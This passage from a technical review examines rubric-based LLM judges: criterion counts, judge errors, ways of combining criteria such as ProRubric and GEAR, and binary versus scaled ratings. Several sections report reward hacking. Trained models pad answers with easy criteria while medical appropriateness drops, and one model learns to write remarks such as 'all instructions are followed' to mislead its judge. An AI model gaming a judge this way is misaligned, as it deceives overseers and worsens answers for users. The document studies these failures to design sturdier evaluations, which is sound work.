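Real judges fall in between. One source of shared error is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the correlation that remained between different marks for the same essay after allowing for the essay's overall level. It averaged 0.26 across the judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. These figures are for ratings and depend strongly on the method of calculation, so they give only a rough idea of $\rho$ for yes/no checks. But if $\rho$ were 0.26, the standard deviation would be 13.9 points for five criteria and 11.6 for thirty.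 Thirty such criteria would average out errors about as well as 3.5 independent ones, and even a much longer list would do no better than 3.8 independent ones.

In Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 short answers to 13 science questions, using a separate ten-point yes/no checklist for each question. Zhu had built the answers from known parts, often replacing a missing point with a sentence on the same topic. The judge was wrong in 4.7% of its verdicts, close to the 5% assumed above, but nearly all of the errors gave false credit. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. For an agent looking for false credit, the relevant rate is 10.4%, which would double the expected amount for both short and long lists.

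The errors were not independent. 5 of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Zhu also simulated a judge with the same error rates but independent errors. Its verdicts on different criteria were as consistent with each other as the real judge's in only 1.7% of the simulations. A loop applies the same list every round, so a criterion that the judge often passes wrongly can be gamed every round. But a designer who checks a sample of verdicts by hand can find those few criteria and rewrite them.

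Adding a second judge may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared several language models with Jev, a specialised judging model that returns only probabilities. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. (The human labels they used as the standard may follow conventions that none of the judges had instructions about, which would explain some of this.)

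The warning about long lists therefore assumes that the later criteria are worse than the earlier ones, which is quite plausible. Someone who has written five careful checks and wants thirty may add reworded versions of the same idea, or items that a response can pass with one stock sentence. If the first five each have a 5% chance of a loophole and the next 25 each have a 20% chance, the expected false credit rises from 5 points to 17.5. False credit could also rise if the criteria all depend on one bias of the judge, or if there are too many for the judge to keep track of.

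### Experiments that varied the number

In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to answer questions that require several searches. For example, to find when a professor's university was founded, the model must first identify the university. A second model writes a few criteria for each step, scores the step on each from −1 to 1, and averages the scores. Both models keep learning, and the second learns to make its step scores add up to 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

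The main experiments used three criteria per step. One, five, seven and nine criteria were also tested on one dataset, with one 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was highest with three, at 42.8%. It fell with five and seven and partly recovered with nine.

This is weak evidence for a short list. With 500 test questions, an accuracy near 43% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and accuracy does not fall steadily as criteria are added. The more informative finding is that nine criteria still covered only about three themes. Most of the repetition came from rewording, and exact copies were rare. So the experiment mostly compared three ideas stated once with about three ideas stated several times, and it can't show what six further ideas would have done.

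The content of the criteria seems to have mattered at least as much as their number. When Tian and colleagues replaced the three criteria written for each step with three fixed ones for the whole dataset, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 38.0% on one dataset and from 65.2% to 63.8% on another.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) points the other way. A model looks at pairs of images for which people have already picked the better one, and writes rubrics that explain the choices. A judge then uses the result to choose between new images. As the number of rubrics rose, the judge's agreement with human preferences rose too:

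| Rubrics written for each training pair | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% |
| 5 | 70.2% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 20 | 74.4% |

The paper attributes this gain to covering more dimensions of quality. But the first column counts the candidate rubrics written for each pair, not the criteria that the judge reads. Each candidate may contain several criteria, and the method merges all the candidates that pass a consistency test into one structured rubric. The experiment therefore shows that drawing on more material helps when writing a rubric, which is not quite the same as showing that a longer rubric is better. Content again had the larger effect. Giving the rubric writer some examples of human preferences, with reasons, raised the same judge's agreement from 70.2% to 85.0%.

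Neither experiment directly tests whether longer lists of criteria are easier to game. In the image experiment, the judge chose between existing images and no system was trying to raise the score, so a criterion with an obvious loophole would do no harm. ARCO did involve optimisation, but it reports how often the final answers were right for each number of criteria, not how far the scores rose without a matching gain in right answers.

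### Too many to follow

Thirty criteria might be too many for a model to handle at once, even if they are distinct and well written. This could be a problem for the writing model as well as the judge. Lehmann's agent copied the checks into the skill, and an agent that did the same with thirty would give the writing model thirty rules to follow on every page.

Models follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested ten models with up to ten instructions for text and six for code, and found that they got steadily worse as the number of instructions rose. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured the limit for GPT-4o mini with rules that only replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, or about 18 when every word needed replacing. GPT-4o mini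 is old, and current models can probably follow more rules, but the rules in a writing skill are harder than swapping words.

A longer list of criteria makes each one less likely to be met, but the output may still meet more of them in total. Kutomanov's review mentions a test in which almost every answer from five models broke at least one rule once there were 80 rules. This result is less alarming than it looks, because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect answer only 1.7% of the time. The review also covers a test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models followed 68% of the 500 instructions, or about 340. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) adds that the strongest models in that test were stable up to a certain number of instructions and declined more sharply beyond it.

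The evidence on judges is thinner. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a study of physics problems set in invented worlds, used an OpenAI model as a judge to check whether answers contained any banned words. The judge rarely made mistakes with lists of 8 and 11 words, but with a list of more than 20, it reported words that were not in the answer and flagged words that were not on the list. One of these errors appeared in 16 of the 18 verdicts on which it disagreed with a second judge. The tests also differed in two other ways, so the length of the list may not be the cause.

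This case also shows that the number of criteria is a poor measure of a judge's workload. A ban on twenty words is one criterion, but the judge has to check for all twenty. Lehmann's buzzword check is similar, and a few lines of code could do it without error if the list of banned words is fixed.

According to Kutomanov, *When Instructions Multiply* also compared a judge with a program on answers that had to follow ten instructions. The judge's result was 0.657 and the program's was 0.213. The gap is a large amount of false credit, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it was due to the number of instructions.

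A designer can avoid overloading the judge by asking about one criterion at a time instead of all at once, though this takes more calls. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their language-model judges both ways and reached the same main conclusions. However, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a finding that judges did better with a detailed rubric and the whole task in view when completeness was important, because judging item by item can hide what is missing overall. Overload is therefore a stronger reason to be careful about how the judge receives a long list than to shorten it. The writer can't take the rules one at a time, because one page has to satisfy them all.

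### Choosing which criteria to keep

The right number also depends on how much a good output has to get right. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, studied four legal tasks that involve checking documents before a business deal. Experienced professionals had written 58 to 73 criteria for each task. The researchers had a language model generate 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task from the documents alone, then measured what share of the professionals' criteria two shorter selections of candidates would cover. One selection used the professionals' rubric as a guide, always adding the candidate that covered the most criteria not yet covered. The other was automatic and did not use that rubric.

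| Criteria kept | Covered by the guided selection | Covered by the automatic selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.5% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 66.2% | 14.4% |
| 30 | 81.6% | 24.3% |
| 60 | 87.6% | 34.9% |
| 200 | 87.6% | 72.2% |

For these tasks, even ten criteria chosen with the answer in hand leave out more than half of what the professionals wanted. But the choice matters far more than the length, since ten from the guided selection cover more than sixty from the automatic one. The automatic method ranked each candidate by its similarity to its nearest neighbours, so it favoured ideas that the model had expressed many times. In other words, it tended to pick duplicates. Generating more candidates of the same kinds added at most 1.5 percentage points of coverage, while searching the documents in a new way, such as going through every contractual obligation, added 6 to 10. (A language model decided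 which criteria matched, with no human check, and the percentages treat all criteria as equally important.)

The first row also shows how much the number of criteria depends on wording. Ten candidates covered about 28 of the professionals' criteria, nearly three each, so some candidates must have been much broader than the criteria they covered. Guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommend splitting most criteria that contain the word "and". Splitting can turn a list of six into a list of twelve without adding any requirements, and, as the half-met medical criteria suggest, the longer list will probably be harder to game. A limit of six would push a designer to combine criteria instead.

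A 150-word landing page has far fewer requirements than a legal memo, so five or six criteria may cover most of them. One way to check for a missing criterion is to try to write a bad page that passes the whole list. A page with an invented statistic in the headline would pass Lehmann's list, so the list needs a sixth check for whether the statistic is true. A seventh is worth adding only if it would fail a bad page that passes the first six.

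## Does it matter more how criteria are combined than how many there are?

Suppose a rubric for medical advice has 30 equally weighted criteria, and one of them determines whether the answer is any good. For the parents of a seriously ill baby, that criterion might be advice to go to hospital at once. One answer includes this advice and meets nine other criteria, so it scores 10 out of 30. Another leaves out the hospital but scores 20 with easy reminders about fluids, rest and thermometers. A weighted sum gives the dangerous answer twice the score of the good one because points from any criterion can make up for a failure on any other, which is called *compensation*.

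Long lists make it easier to compensate for failing the decisive criterion by passing others. They reduce that criterion's weight as much as they reduce the weight of each loophole, so with 30 equally weighted criteria, failing it lowers the score by only 3.3 points out of 100. Cutting the list to five would give the decisive criterion more weight but leave 25 requirements unchecked. The alternative is to keep all 30 and change how the score combines them.

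### Groups in which every criterion must hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this alternative in reinforcement learning with a method called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and during training the judge gives one yes/no verdict per paragraph. A group earns points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

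$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the sum of their weights. The value $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, so one failure makes the product zero.

This changes what the model gains by improving on a single criterion. If each criterion $j$ holds independently with probability $p_j$, the gain in expected score from raising $p_i$ is

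$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

In a group of four where the other three criteria each hold with probability 0.3, going from never meeting the fourth to always meeting it earns $0.3^3 = 0.027$ of the group's weight. If the others hold with probability 0.9, it earns 0.729. Under a weighted sum with equal weights it would earn 0.25 in both cases. Grouping therefore makes an isolated easy point nearly worthless and makes the last missing piece very valuable. (The two methods break even when the others hold with probability 0.63.)

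Each paragraph also ends with a *failure clause*, which names something that fails the group whatever else the answer contains. In one training question, a person has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric had 32 criteria and gave 8 points for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the person had just said, against 10 for listing concrete warning signs. ProRubric turned the 32 into these four groups:

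| Group | Weight | What fails it, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | No advice to get urgent care, no warning against eating or drinking first, or a suggestion that there is no hurry |
| Possible causes | 118 | Only harmless causes, no explanation of how the two pains may be linked, or a definite diagnosis |
| Tests to expect | 36 | No outline of the examination and tests, or no CT scan of both areas |
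| Clear communication | 20 | Unexplained jargon, or no closing reminder of the main safety message |

The example also shows two weaknesses. Recognising the emergency carries only 59 of the 233 points, because a group's weight depends on how many criteria somebody wrote about that stage and how they weighted them. An answer that fails this group can still score 75%, so points from other groups can make up for the failure. Within the group, an answer that sends the person straight to hospital but omits the warning about food loses as many points as one that says there is no hurry.

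### What changed in training

The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical questions, testing several ways of combining the criteria and running each three times. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the results on two measures. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which are the kind the model had trained on. *Appropriateness* is the score on a second set of HealthBench criteria, which physicians wrote and the training never used. They cover whether the answer gets the decision right for this person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly or makes it hard to find.

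| Score used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score from 1 to 10 for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
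| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Training on the weighted sum of the criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of those points, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Limiting length shortened answers by 42% but recovered only 1.1 points, so padding is not the main cause. In a shorter answer, meeting the easy criteria is still the simplest way to earn points.

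Giving each group one of four levels of credit worked about as well as the all-or-nothing rule, so that rule doesn't seem to be what helped. Yes/no verdicts weren't necessary either. For the overall score, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls implicit aggregation, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one mark from 1 to 10. This is close to the kind of rating Lehmann rules out, yet it matched ProRubric in medicine, and its three runs finished within 0.2 points of each other. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

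The failure clauses added 2.3 points, about as much as scores vary between runs. The test also removed only sentences that explicitly mentioned failure, so some failure clauses may have remained. Using a single group kept appropriateness the same but lowered coverage, probably because the model had less to learn from. GRPO compares eight answers to the same question, and with one verdict per answer, all eight scored the same in about two-thirds of these sets.

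DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, which might have favoured the method. But when another model wrote them, appropriateness fell by less than two points in a matched run. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a third company, gave 14.4 to the model trained on the weighted sum, 20.3 to the one trained with ProRubric, 21.6 to the one trained on the overall score and 22.4 to the one trained on the unaltered criteria in groups. The advantage over the weighted sum is therefore fairly well supported, but the order of the other three depends on the judge.

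None of these versions reached the untrained model's 54.1. Their answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because adding material for another group still earns points. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared answers without a rubric, it chose the untrained model over ProRubric in only 33% of the pairs where it picked a winner. GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80%. Both chose the untrained model more often than the one trained on the weighted sum.

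In the paper's appendix, ProRubric reached a better compromise when training included a moderate KL penalty on drifting from the original model. It scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, in answers of about 4,900 characters. It gained less coverage but kept most of the original appropriateness. The same penalty did little for the weighted sum, which scored 27.9 and 27.7. A penalty four times as strong kept both methods close to the untrained model, so they learned little.

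Fine-tuning the model on ready-made answers did even better in this subject. The answers were published with the training data, and each was the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, higher than the untrained model's score, and coverage matched ProRubric's. The gains may be due more to the quality of the answers than to the method, and the same training lowered scores on medical exam questions and a hard science test. Still, the result suggests that using a rubric to choose the best of a few answers is much safer than optimising against that rubric for hundreds of steps.

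### Testing a score before optimising it

Some of this was predictable from the score alone. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, edited them in ways that should not help a patient, and recorded how each score changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
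| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer gains about six points by dropping its key advice and naming one more item. Grouping removes the reward for naming things, and the failure clauses heavily penalize the needless test. However, deleting the key advice lowers the score very little under any of the three methods. For the grouped scores, the incentive formula suggests this is because an answer that already fails something else in the group has no points left to lose there.

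Anyone who runs an evaluation loop can try the same test in a few minutes. For example, they could delete the sentence on the landing page that explains what the product does and see whether the pass rate drops.

### A missing criterion or a bad sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues first reported that rubric training can raise the score while making answers worse. They attribute this to rubrics that leave out important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the problem is the weighted sum used to combine the criteria. An experiment in its appendix supports both explanations.

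The researchers added one criterion to every list, requiring the answer to address what the person asked, stay within that scope and suit the person asking. They gave it as much weight as an average ProRubric group. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, nearly as much as grouping the existing criteria did. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. Coverage did not get worse in either case.

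The extra criterion alone added 8.2 points, ProRubric alone added 10.8, and the two together added 17.1, almost the sum of the separate gains. A missing criterion and a bad way of combining the others therefore seem to be separate problems with separate remedies. The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method because it is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria used to measure success, which is a fair reason for caution about the size of the gain. But a designer who knows what the final test will measure should usually include it in the rubric.

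In Ryu and colleagues' experiment, adding two checks of the whole answer had almost no effect. Weight may explain the difference, since those checks were two more items on a long list, while this criterion counted as much as a whole group.

### Changing the weights

The researchers also tried changing the weights so that the decisive criterion would count for more. They tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weight of duplicates and formatting criteria to zero, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before.

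The critical criteria made up 13.5% of the list. If all the original weights had been equal, tripling them would have raised their share of the points to about 38%, leaving the other 62% for easier items. This experiment also comes close to a direct test of shorter lists. Duplicates and formatting criteria were nearly a fifth of the total, so the model trained on a list that was effectively a fifth shorter, and it did not behave any better. (A much shorter list might have, and the other changes to the weights could have hidden a small benefit.)

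The weights that a designer sets may not be the ones that take effect, either. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure a criterion's influence by how much higher the judge scores answers that meet it than answers that don't. For yes/no verdicts, this is

$$\Delta_k = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{met}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not met})$$

and the effective weight is $w_k \Delta_k$. Suppose a judge passes 95% of the answers that meet each of two criteria. Among answers that don't, it passes 5% on the first criterion and 65% on the second. The first then has three times the influence of the second, although both have the same nominal weight. A vague criterion loses influence in this way without anybody deciding that it should.

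Correcting for this is hard. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to give every criterion the same influence, the share of answer sets that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small $\Delta_k$ also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. They got better results by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers.

Weights matter much less when nothing is optimising the score. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same criteria and verdicts to choose between existing answers, changing only the weighting. Accuracy stayed between 71.3% and 73.3% across four schemes and two judges. All four schemes were weighted averages, so the experiment doesn't test groups or vetoes. Still, the result helps explain why a weighted sum can look harmless in a trial. Answers not written to please the judge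 are unlikely to meet 20 easy criteria at the expense of the decisive one.

### Where grouping helped less

For other subjects, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures appropriateness with four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the person's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The results in dialogue resembled those in medicine. ProRubric removed nearly all of the 7.1-point loss, and the overall score removed almost as much.

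In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost, while grouping the original criteria, using an overall score and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2. The researchers suggest that the original wording overburdens the judge when several demanding criteria must hold together. This may be right, but the number of criteria can't be the reason, since the science lists averaged 7.5 criteria and the others 27 to 32. In science, it took both grouping and rewriting to get most of the benefit.

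ProRubric also scored slightly lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a test of answers that survey scientific literature (61.1 against 62.9). The trained model tended to summarise the main approaches and leave out rare ones. When a good answer is one that mentions as many relevant things as possible, giving credit for each one is reasonable.

Writing is the most relevant subject for a landing page, and training on the weighted sum did not make it worse. In one run of each method, appropriateness was 38.9 for the untrained model, 58.4 after training on the weighted sum, 64.1 with ProRubric and 66.0 with the overall score. Judges without a rubric also preferred the model trained on the weighted sum in nearly every pair they could tell apart. The researchers don't know why writing improved. One possibility is that few writing tasks depend on a single decision the way triage does, so a piece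 with many small strengths may simply be better writing.

### Criteria that depend on one another

In some rubrics, one criterion only makes sense if another is met. For example, a specific number in a headline deserves much less credit if the agent invented it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* that a weighted sum still gives credit for the invented number, even when the judge has assessed both criteria correctly.

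Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw links between criteria before training. A *prerequisite* link, which can be weak or strong, means that one criterion supports another. An *activation* link means that one criterion decides whether another applies at all. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical caution should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. The score then discounts each criterion according to how well its supporting criteria hold:

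$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left( \hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji} \right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's probability that criterion $i$ holds, the product runs over the criteria $j$ that support criterion $i$, and $\hat{q}_j$ is the adjusted probability of criterion $j$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that criterion $i$ keeps if criterion $j$ does not hold. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for activation.

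Suppose the judge assigns a 90% probability to the headline containing a number but only 10% to the number being true, and the link is strong. The credit for the number is $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.25$. If the probability that the number is true is 90% instead, the credit is 0.83.

They trained two small models on medical, writing and legal tasks, with three runs per method. These are the average scores for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B:

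| How the training score combined the criteria | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 |
| Links between random pairs of criteria | 65.6 |
| Real links, with no credit if the support is missing | 64.0 |
| Conditions written into the criteria, then a weighted sum | 69.9 |
| Real links, all with the same discount | 70.0 |
| GEAR | 72.6 |

The random links show that discounting credit helps only when the links are real. The strict rule, which removes all credit for a criterion if one it depends on fails, did worse than ignoring the links. When the discounts were made steadily harsher, the average score peaked at GEAR's default setting and fell to 68.0 at the harshest one tested. The likely cause is errors by the judge, because under the strict rule one wrong "no" on a supporting criterion removes the credit for everything that depends on it. In cases that people had labelled, Lv and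 colleagues found that the strict rule kept only 23% of the credit that answers deserved on dependent criteria, while GEAR kept 65%.

ProRubric's strict groups did not have this problem, perhaps because the judge read each group as a whole and gave one verdict. The judge could ignore a trivial omission, which a program that multiplies separate verdicts can't do.

The scores in this table come from the benchmarks' own rubrics, so they are closer to measuring coverage than appropriateness. A model could raise its scores and still make the decision hard to find in its answers. People compared 250 pairs of answers and preferred GEAR's to the weighted sum's in 73% of the pairs that were not ties, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the advice was correct.

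For a short list, writing the condition into each criterion (the fourth row of the table) may be the most useful method. It gave more than half of GEAR's gain and needs no formula. For a landing page, "the headline contains a specific number" would become "the headline contains a specific number that the product information supports".

### When to make a criterion non-negotiable

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the strictest rule in reinforcement learning, giving an answer credit only if it met every criterion. The task was following complicated instructions, with about six to ten criteria per conversation. Training with this rule raised the model's score from 51.4% to 58.1%, while rewarding the fraction of criteria met raised it to 53.6%. (The paper reports 55.7% for a half-and-half mixture, but the mixture's three category scores average only 52.8%.) The final test also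 counted an answer only if it met every criterion, which favours the strict rule. Even so, the fractional reward did better in one category, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, by 64.4% to 56.4%.

A strict rule fits this task because the user asked for everything on the list. It also means that an answer fails if it misses any added criterion. Early in training, the model had learned to write remarks that misled the judge, such as "all instructions are followed". He et al. added a criterion against such remarks and another against answers that break off, and report that these solved the problem. With a weighted sum of eight criteria, the remark would have lost the answer one point in eight and might have gained it several.

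All-or-nothing scores can keep a keep-or-revert loop from registering partial progress. If a page fails three of the four criteria in a group and the agent fixes one, the group still fails and the score stays the same, so Lehmann's rule reverts the edit as a tie. The agent would have to fix all three problems in one edit to raise the score. Partial credit avoids this, and it did not worsen results in the medical experiments.

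Other scoring systems mix the two approaches. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on questions about images and labels each criterion as essential or additional. The score is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, has gates, which set the score to zero, and blockers, which cap it at a level such as 0.60. Everything else earns partial credit. Four of the models tested earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so pass/fail scoring would hardly have distinguished them.

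A landing-page loop could treat the truth of every claim as a gate and add up the other checks as before. If the judge found an invented statistic, the page would score zero, however many other checks it passed. The gate would still depend on the judge's accuracy. A judge like the one in Zhu's test of short science answers would almost never reject an honest page, but it would miss about one invented statistic in ten, and a page with a missed statistic could still earn every other point.

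## Do judges answer yes/no questions more reliably than they give ratings?

Lehmann thought judges make fewer mistakes with yes/no questions than with ratings. Whether that is true matters because a gate is only as reliable as its judge.

"Reliable" can mean three things here. A judge is *consistent* if it gives the same verdict when it sees the same page again, or if other judges give that verdict too. It *agrees with people* if its verdicts match those of human readers. Its verdicts are *valid* if they measure what the designer wants to know. A program that counts words is perfectly consistent and agrees with people who count them, but the count is not a valid measure of how persuasive a page is.

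Consistency and agreement are easier to measure than validity. For verdicts, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters. For ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order in which two raters put the items.

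In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled 25 items from a test of the language model Minerva-7B. They agreed on whether the model had made a correction in 84% of the items. One counted 13 corrections and the other 11, so they would agree on about 50% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.68. On a five-level scale, the same annotations matched on 68% of items, with a kappa of 0.54.

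This is only weak evidence for two options. Merging levels can't lower the percentage of agreement, since labels that matched before still match. With only 25 items, the standard error of the first kappa is about 0.15, so the difference between the kappas could easily be luck. A change of rater gives slightly better evidence. One of the two original annotators was a language model that applied the scale differently, and replacing it with a person raised the five-level kappa from 0.42 to 0.54, but the final count of corrections was eleven both times.

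### The practitioners' case

Hamel Husain, an engineer who writes about testing AI products, recommends pass/fail verdicts over ratings from 1 to 5. hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) gives two main reasons. Raters disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and they choose middle values to avoid hard decisions. Pass/fail verdicts are also faster because nobody has to debate whether an answer is a 3 or a 4. To track gradual improvement, a designer can split a quality into several checks, such as whether an answer includes each of five expected facts, and count the passes.

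Willison (2024), in *30th October 2024*, summarises Husain's method for building a judge. An expert in the subject decides whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, yes or no, and explains each verdict in a written critique to preserve the nuance that the verdict leaves out. Husain prefers one expert to several because this keeps the verdicts consistent, but it does so only because there is no other expert to disagree.

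The best argument for pass/fail is probably that it exposes vague criteria, because the rater has to work out what a pass requires. On a rating scale, a rater who can't decide between a 3 and a 4 can write 3.5 without working out what separates them.

Still, raters sometimes give similar ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of a language model's responses had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The ICC for the average of all nine was 0.996, so the raters agreed on the level of the scores as well as their order.

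Husain also argues that ratings need larger samples to detect a difference. This is true only if the scale adds a lot of noise. Suppose quality is normally distributed and a check passes a share $p$ of outputs. For detecting a small shift in quality, the verdicts keep this fraction of the information in the full score:

$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p\,(1-p)}$$

Here $z$ is the cut-off in standard deviations from the mean, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve there. If half the outputs pass, the fraction is 64%, so yes/no verdicts need about 1.6 times as many examples. At Lehmann's final pass rate of 92%, the fraction is 30% and they need 3.3 times as many. Ratings would do worse than a check that half the outputs pass only if the scale added noise with a variance more than 57% of the variance in quality.

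### How many levels can a judge tell apart?

ELITR-Bench, which tests language models as meeting assistants, gives some evidence that long scales add little. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) reports that GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10, but compared with human reference scores its ratings fell into only three groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. A designer could therefore learn almost nothing from a rise from 7 to 9. *CQA-Eval* (2025) reduced a five-point scale for clinical answers to three points because the finer steps added variability but no value.

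These results support a three-level scale more than a two-level one. If a judge can tell three groups apart, a yes/no question merges two of them. But a short scale doesn't guarantee that the judge will agree with a human rater. Perez Tapia and colleagues used a scale of 0, 1 and 2 to compare three systems for answering questions about meetings. The judge and a human rater ranked the same system first but disagreed on the order of the other two.

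In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents design software specifications, adding a third verdict to the same criteria made judges only slightly less consistent. Language models judged 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion, nine times each. When the verdicts were "satisfied" and "not satisfied", two judgements of the same pair agreed 94.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.836. When the judges also had to separate requirements that the response contradicted from those it merely failed to meet, agreement was 92.3% and kappa was 0.819.

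On a smaller sample, a single model judgement agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). The models agreed with each other more often than with people, which suggests they share some errors or conventions. So their consistency overstates their accuracy, even on yes/no questions.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared longer scales. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale.

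The paper recommends a 0 to 5 scale, but this is weak support for short scales because the longest scale did nearly as well as the shortest. It doesn't support yes/no questions, which were not in the comparison. Raters could also use fractions, so 3.7 out of 5 could express the same opinion as 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore tested the effect of the numbers printed on the scale, not the number of levels available. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people judging machine-written text were more consistent on fine scales than on coarse or yes/no ones.

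The task affected agreement far more than the scale did. On the 0-to-5 scale, the ICC between people and models was 0.905 for how similar two sentences are, but 0.517 for answers to open-ended questions. This gap is partly misleading, because the average difference between human and model scores was smaller on the open-ended questions, at 8.5% of the scale against 10.2%. The ICC was lower because it compares the raters' differences with the differences between items, and it falls when the items are hard to tell apart. The same problem arises in a loop when the latest version is only slightly better than the last.

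### Finer scales and steadier judges

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, changed the number of levels and the instructions separately. Item response theory comes from exam design, where it estimates a student's ability and the properties of the questions together. Here it estimates each output's hidden quality $\theta$ from the judge's ratings $Y$:

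$$P(Y \ge k \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

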